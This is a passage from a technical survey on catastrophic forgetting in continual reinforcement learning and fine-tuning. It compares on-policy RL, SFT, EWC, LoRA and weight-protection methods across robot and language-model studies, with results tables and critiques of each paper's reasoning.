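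Other methods assign each task a sparse part of one network and let new tasks reuse parts assigned to earlier ones. Hu and colleagues describe one such method, MaskNet, which keeps the weights fixed and learns a mask for each task that sets how strongly each weight contributes. It combines masks from earlier tasks to speed up learning. Like PackNet, MaskNet protects against forgetting, but it can adjust how a new task uses old weights, whereas PackNet reuses them all unchanged.

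### Whether safety constraints survive a sudden change

An agent may have to remember a safety rule as well as a skill. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy agents whose environment changed abruptly while the safety rule stayed the same. Two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, had to run within a speed limit while repeatedly losing and regaining legs. A robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The agents were told when each change happened.

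Constrained policy optimization (CPO), an on-policy method that limits expected safety costs, did not reliably prevent violations of the rule. Violations rose sharply when the arm switched from the faucet task to the button task, and rose again when the button task returned, even though the agent had already learned to do it more safely.

Coursey and colleagues also tested Safe EWC, which adds EWC to PPO's actor and subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. The table gives averages over five runs. Cost is the number of steps above the speed limit for the running robots, and the sum of the mug's tilt in degrees for the arm.

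| Agent | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

EWC alone did not make PPO safe, because it preserves the policy's unsafe behaviour along with the rest. Forgetting on HalfCheetah was 0.242 of the reward range both with and without EWC. On the arm tasks, EWC reduced forgetting from 0.440 to 0.366.

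Safe EWC avoided CPO's sharp rise in violations on the arm, but it rarely completed the tasks. An arm that barely moves won't tip the mug, so the low cost is weak evidence that the agent remembered how to work safely. The Ant result is more convincing because Safe EWC had about a third of CPO's cost with almost the same reward.

The study by Coursey and colleagues doesn't establish that protecting the weights helped. They did not test PPO without EWC but with the safety cost subtracted from its reward, so the changed reward could explain all of the improvement. When they moved the cost from the reward to the loss, the results were identical to those of PPO with EWC. This is what one would expect if the recorded cost entered the loss as a constant, because a constant has no gradient and can't change the weights.

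Their other proposal, Cost-Fisher EWC, gives less protection to weights that mattered in unsafe situations. It divides each sample's contribution to the Fisher information by 1 plus its cost, so a sample with the mug tipped by 90 degrees counts 1/91 as much as a safe one. This leaves the agent free to change its unsafe behaviour but gives it no incentive to do so. The method's costs remained close to those of PPO with EWC in all three environments.

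## Why on-policy training of large pretrained models often forgets less

In the parking study, a PPO agent lost nearly everything it had learned about one task while training on later ones. Large pretrained models often forget far less when trained further with similar on-policy algorithms, even without measures to prevent forgetting.

### A different comparison

Most studies of large models compare on-policy reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of answers that people or another model wrote. SAC kept its parking skill longer than PPO because its buffer still held data from the old task, but an SFT dataset contains only answers for the new task, so the model has no old data to rehearse. On-policy RL can therefore forget less than SFT in large models even though PPO forgets sooner than SAC in small ones. In *RL's Razor*,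 Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a detailed explanation of this gap between RL and SFT, but note that they did not study off-policy algorithms that keep collecting data, such as SAC.

The usual RL algorithm in these studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It uses PPO's probability ratio and clipping but has no critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $R$ with the mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of the group's rewards:

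$$\hat A = \frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. Some versions also penalize the KL divergence from an earlier policy.

### From small changes in behaviour to less forgetting

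The argument of *RL's Razor* has three steps:

1. The further a model's answers on the new task move from those of the base model (the model before this training), the more it forgets elsewhere.
2. Among the many ways to solve a new task, on-policy training tends to find one close to the base model.
3. On-policy training therefore forgets less.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured forgetting by testing the language model on six general benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models using RL or SFT with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old skills. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks hardly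 changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply when the new task was maths. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

The reason on-policy training forgets less was studied in a small network that could be retrained hundreds of times. The network had already learned to label pictures of digits and clothes, and was then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label was correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so many different policies were perfect. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any label of the right parity.

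In these runs, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{tuned})$, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. No measure of how far the weights or internal activations had moved explained more than 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

A further experiment shows that RL's advantage does not depend on learning from rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues created an SFT dataset whose labels always had the right parity but otherwise matched the base network's output distribution as closely as possible. SFT on this dataset caused even less forgetting than RL.

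The second step of the argument rests on how on-policy training changes probabilities. Suppose answers A and B are both correct, and a base model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other 50%. If we sample its answers and keep only the correct ones, 80% are A and 20% are B. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, this one has the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{base})$, here 0.69. Training on an SFT dataset that always gives B would move the model to a divergence of 2.30.

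On-policy RL repeats this kind of reweighting in small steps. Under certain conditions, it ends at the perfect policy closest to the base model. But the proof assumes that each round of training carries out the reweighting almost exactly, and that the possible policies form a mathematical family that generally excludes neural networks. In the example, ordinary gradient steps don't reweight the answers this way. If the model has one adjustable score for each answer, a step raises A's score four times as much as B's, so training drifts toward always answering A. That policy has a divergence of 0.92 from the base model, but is still much closer to it than always answering B.

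The proof and the measurements also use opposite directions of the KL divergence. Forgetting follows $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{tuned})$ most closely, while the proof shows that RL minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{base})$. In the digit experiment, the second direction still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, so the difference mattered little. The two should also give similar results in theory because, for any fixed total probability of a wrong answer, both are smallest when the correct answers keep their original proportions, as A and B did above. But a real network can't set its probabilities for each question separately, so minimizing one direction may lead to a different solution than minimizing the other.

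Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a large change in behaviour on a new task should damage performance on old ones, and this is the weakest part of the explanation.

### Which part of reinforcement learning matters

RL differs from SFT in at least two ways. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it also learns from wrong answers by making them less likely. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

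| Source of the answers | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current policy | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| A fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method. Its 1–0 version weights correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just generated. SimPO trains the model to prefer the correct answer in a fixed pair. The two on-policy methods had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, while SimPO's trade-off resembled SFT's. At the same skill level, the on-policy methods also stayed closer to the base model. On-policy data therefore mattered more than negative examples, although the test covered only one task and one model.

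Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one task, then tested it on the other tasks, on harder maths and on two sets of safety questions. The table shows changes in accuracy for the largest Llama model, in percentage points. A negative loss means that accuracy improved.

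| New task | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere with SFT | Gain with GRPO | Loss elsewhere with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Lowering SFT's learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models learned the new task less well, even with more training. GRPO forgot roughly as little without its KL penalty as with it, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE, which doesn't compare answers within a group, usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little.

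### When the new skill is within reach

SFT often forgets more than RL, which is surprising given a common view of their objectives. SFT minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{ideal}\,\|\,\text{tuned})$, where the ideal is the best policy for the task. This divergence is large when the model rarely does something the ideal policy does often, so SFT should spread probability widely. RL with a KL penalty minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{ideal})$, which is large when the model does things the ideal policy rarely does. RL can keep this divergence small by concentrating on one kind of behaviour, so it might be expected to lose old skills more readily.

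Chen and colleagues use a simple model to show when this expectation fails. Each possible output is a point on a line. The ideal policy puts 75% of the probability in an old cluster around −3 and 25% in a new cluster around 3.5. They measure learning and forgetting by how much the learner's distribution overlaps each cluster, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the learner is a single bell curve that starts near the old cluster, it has to leave that cluster to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new cluster had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 with SFT and 0.70 with RL, so RL caused slightly more forgetting.

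The ranking reversed, with RL forgetting less than SFT, when the learner had two bell curves, one near the old cluster and one at 0.5. RL slid the second curve to the new cluster and left the first almost unchanged. SFT stretched the second curve toward the new data and also moved probability away from the first, so the overlap with the old cluster fell by 0.12. A large pretrained model probably resembles this learner, since it can already do many things and often has some ability at the new task.

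RL's advantage depends on that head start. The second curve began 3 units from its target, and when Chen and colleagues increased the distance to between 4 and 6 units, RL began to forget as well.

The example gives a useful intuition but not a full explanation. The formula that links RL to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{ideal})$ holds only if the objective includes a KL penalty, because the penalty makes the base model's old behaviour part of the ideal. But in the experiments with real models, those trained with GRPO usually kept old skills even without the penalty.

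### How fresh the data has to be

Generating new answers for every update takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested less compute-intensive alternatives. SFT on correct answers that the base model had generated once still caused severe forgetting. In another version, the current model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the questions. In tests on two Qwen models and two tasks, SFT on these answers caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of SFT on another model's answers. SFT on answers that GRPO had produced during its own training caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

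SFT on a base model's own correct answers can cause a lot of forgetting, which is a problem for the theory in *RL's Razor*. According to the theory, this training should cause very little forgetting, because the answers are samples from the distribution of correct answers closest to the base model. But a Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning general knowledge this way, compared with 28.9 points after SFT on another model's answers and 0.3 points after GRPO.

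This probably happened because training moved the model past the distribution the answers came from. There were at most five answers per question, and a model can memorize them instead of keeping its original range. Consistent with this, the divergence from the base model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Sampling fresh answers would reveal such drift, because the model would then train on its new behavior and its consequences.

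The correlation between forgetting and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{tuned})$ was only 0.52 across the two smaller models, all tasks and all three methods. The divergence clearly separated GRPO from both kinds of SFT but often failed to show which kind of SFT caused more forgetting. Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

### Robot models that learn one task after another

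The experiments above trained a model on one new task. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind CKA-RL, tested sequences of tasks. It used vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The main model had 7 billion weights and learned with GRPO in a simulator.

They did not train all the weights directly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it from two much smaller matrices:

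$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a $4{,}096\times 4{,}096$ matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. One can add $BA$ to $W_0$ after training, so the finished model is no larger than the original.

The first experiments used three sets of five tasks. One set varied the position of a bowl, one varied the object to pick up, and one required longer sequences of movements. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. Forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed, measured in percentage points.

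| Tasks | Sequential fine-tuning | Forgetting | EWC | All tasks at once | Change on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 81.2 | 0.3 | 66.1 | 85.8 | +5.6 |
| Objects | 93.2 | 1.0 | 82.6 | 95.7 | +5.8 |
| Longer tasks | 89.8 | −2.4 | 86.6 | 90.5 | +3.3 |

The last column shows how sequential fine-tuning affected success on five similar tasks that the model never practised. EWC reduced success because it restricted learning when there was almost no forgetting to prevent. Doubling the training on the weakest task closed most of the remaining gap to training on all tasks at once.

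Hu and colleagues then changed the environment more directly by giving each task its own camera position, lighting or robot base position. Forgetting was −0.5 points with different cameras, 0.2 with different lighting and 0.6 with different robot positions. It stayed under 2 points with other task orders and with two other robot models in other simulators. The model also retained its skills well in a sequence of 30 tasks.

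These conditions favoured keeping old skills. The tasks within a set were similar, and the researchers chose tasks on which the starting model already had some success. The written instruction also specified the task, so the model could learn different actions for the same camera image without conflict.

To find out what prevented forgetting, Hu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on the position tasks. The second column below is calculated from their final success and forgetting scores.

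| Version | Success right after training | Final success | Forgetting | Final success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| SFT instead of RL | 93 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| No LoRA | 40 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Small network | 22 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

SFT on a fixed set of 432 demonstrations taught the individual tasks better than RL did, but the SFT model then lost most of what it had learned.

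The small network's forgetting score of 11.4 understates its losses, because the score measures only the success lost on a task after the network has trained on it. The network's average success rate was 66.8% before the sequence began, but success on each later task had fallen by an average of 63.4 points by the time training on that task started. Right after training, the network succeeded only about 22% of the time, a third of its original rate, so the score could include little further loss.

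On-policy learning therefore did not prevent a small network from forgetting here, just as it did not preserve PPO's parking skill. Network size is one possible explanation, but the two models also differed in design and earlier training. The small network, with 12 million weights, was prepared with only 30 demonstrations, while the large model had also learned from huge collections of images, text and robot data.

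Hu and colleagues argue that a large model has so many weights that the changes needed for a new task rarely affect old knowledge, because random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. That argument alone can't explain the difference between the large and small models, because even in 12 million dimensions the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically only about 0.0003. Gradients are also not random, so a direct measurement is more informative. The researchers used Fisher information to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the new task's gradients pointed toward weights that mattered for the earlier training. The result was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

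The result without LoRA may also be due to the learning rate. The researchers kept all the other RL settings the same, but a learning rate that suits LoRA may be too high when every weight can change. Success right after training was only about 40%, below the initial 56.9%, so training was going badly even before later tasks could cause forgetting. In the language experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting with RL even though the weight changes were not low-rank, so LoRA is not always necessary.

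Low rank may not explain why LoRA reduces forgetting either. With a rank of 512, the weight changes had almost as high an effective rank as those of full training, but forgetting was still only 0.6 points. The changes were much smaller, however, with a nuclear norm (a measure of a matrix's total size) of 0.42, compared with 4.31 for full training. Hu and colleagues also found that full training concentrated very complex changes in a few layers, which may have overwritten what those layers had learned.

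### What happens on less familiar tasks

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* argues that earlier studies underestimated how much models forget during RL. Some used datasets that were years older than the model, so the model might have seen similar material in pretraining, and others used only a narrow range of tasks. The paper's benchmark has five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025: medical images, routes through a grid, mathematics with diagrams, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. Before training, the models did poorly on these tasks and gave the correct answers a fairly low probability.

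The researchers trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images and text, on the five tasks in turn. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of the model with 4 billion weights. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio for each whole answer instead of one for each token (a word or part of a word).

| Method | Right after each task | After all five tasks |
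|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 |

GSPO lost about 14 points and SFT about 22, so RL caused less forgetting, but still a lot. Accuracy fell most on the grid routes, from 85.85% to 43.20% with GSPO and from 72.79% to 5.70% with SFT. Abilities from pretraining also declined. The average on a separate set of general benchmarks fell from 59.50 to 50.90 after GSPO and to 44.89 after SFT.

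The RL models reasoned step by step before answering, while the SFT models learned to answer directly, so the difference between them may come partly from the reasoning rather than from on-policy data. GSPO's own performance loss doesn't depend on the comparison with SFT, and it is enough to refute the claim that on-policy RL by itself prevents forgetting.

The results don't directly contradict those of Hu and colleagues, who used LoRA to train a robot model on tasks that were similar to each other and that it could already partly do. For the image-and-text models, all the weights were trained, and the tasks were less alike and less familiar. These tasks may have been closer to the case in the two-cluster example where RL led to forgetting because the new skill was far from anything the learner could do. Forgetting rose sharply when Hu and colleagues removed LoRA, but no LoRA runs were reported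 for the image-and-text models, so it is unclear whether LoRA would have prevented most of their forgetting.

### Measuring the change on old tasks

The paper's main theoretical objection is that KL divergence on the new task is the wrong quantity to control. A model can behave much as before on the new task while its answers to old questions change, because the same weights affect both. GRPO's usual KL penalty applies only to questions from the current task. Using it raised the 4-billion-weight model's final accuracy by 3.7 points but lowered a 2-billion-weight model's by 2 points, and both models learned the new tasks less well.

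A penalty on old questions would come with a guarantee. Suppose $\eta(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ on an old task, rewards differ by at most $B$, and answers have up to $H$ tokens. Then

$$|\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})-\eta(\pi)| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

$\bar D$ is the average per-token $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$, measured on old questions and answers sampled from the old policy. The proof first bounds the change in reward by the change in the probabilities of whole answers. It then uses Pinsker's inequality to bound that change in terms of the KL divergence over whole answers, which is the sum of the divergences at each token.

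The guarantee is very conservative. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, an average divergence of 0.001 per token gives a limit on the lost reward slightly above 1, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require an average divergence below about 0.00001 per token. A model can also change its wording a great deal without giving more wrong answers, so a large divergence on old tasks doesn't prove that it has forgotten them.

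The objection therefore limits the claim in *RL's Razor* without refuting it. Divergence on the new task can predict forgetting when behaviour on old and new tasks changes together, as it apparently did in the digit experiment, but it is not guaranteed to when the tasks are very different. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* also says that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage partly to GRPO's KL penalty, but their main RL runs didn't use one.

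The four papers are easy to confuse because they use different versions of the KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues call $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{tuned})$ the forward direction, whereas Hu and colleagues use that name for $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{base})$.

| Source | Divergence | Task | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, experiments | From base to tuned model | New | Predicts forgetting |
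| Shenfeld and colleagues, proof | From tuned to base model | New | RL keeps it small |
| Chen and colleagues, SFT | From ideal to tuned model | New | SFT minimizes it |
| Chen and colleagues, RL | From tuned to ideal model | New | RL with a KL penalty minimizes it |
| Hu and colleagues | From tuned to base model | New | Explains why RL forgets less |
| *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* | From old to current policy | Old | Limits the possible loss |

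In this table, "from $P$ to $Q$" means $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$.

### Protecting the weights that moved most

Old questions are often unavailable, for example for privacy reasons. Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that the same paper proposes, therefore protects weights instead. EWC would estimate each weight's importance with extra gradient calculations, while CPO simply checks how far each weight moved during training:

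1. After each task, it ranks the weights within every weight matrix or other parameter group by how far they moved.
2. It adds those that moved most to a protected set $S$. For the 4-billion-weight model, it selects the top 2.5% after each task.
3. On the next task, it penalizes changes to the protected weights:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|$$

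Here $\tilde\theta$ holds the weights at the end of the previous task, and $|S|$ is the number of protected weights. Like EWC, CPO requires information about when a task ends.

The justification is that RL should move a weight further if the policy is more sensitive to it. The supporting proof covers plain gradient descent, where a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher information times a factor $C_k$. Ranking weights by movement is therefore correct if $C_k is similar for all of them, and a weaker condition is enough to make the selection useful. But the experiments used AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. A weight with small but consistent gradients can move as far as one with large gradients, so the proof doesn't fully apply.

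With CPO, the 4-billion-weight model's accuracy averaged 69.73% immediately after each task and 67.32% at the end, while GSPO, the method CPO builds on, ended at 55.93%. The choice of weights mattered, since protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.15%. Squaring the changes in the penalty instead of taking their absolute values also lowered final accuracy, to 57.36%. A squared penalty has little effect on very small changes, so many protected weights drifted slightly. The absolute penalty pulls weights back equally hard at any distance, which kept most of them almost still.

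CPO also raised the average on the general benchmarks from the original 59.50 to 64.30, although accuracy on one test of everyday photographs fell from 68.24 to 49.41. The 8-billion-weight model lost less than 2 points over the five tasks, but the 2-billion-weight model fell from 65.34% to 53.82%, even though CPO protected 10% of its weights after each task.
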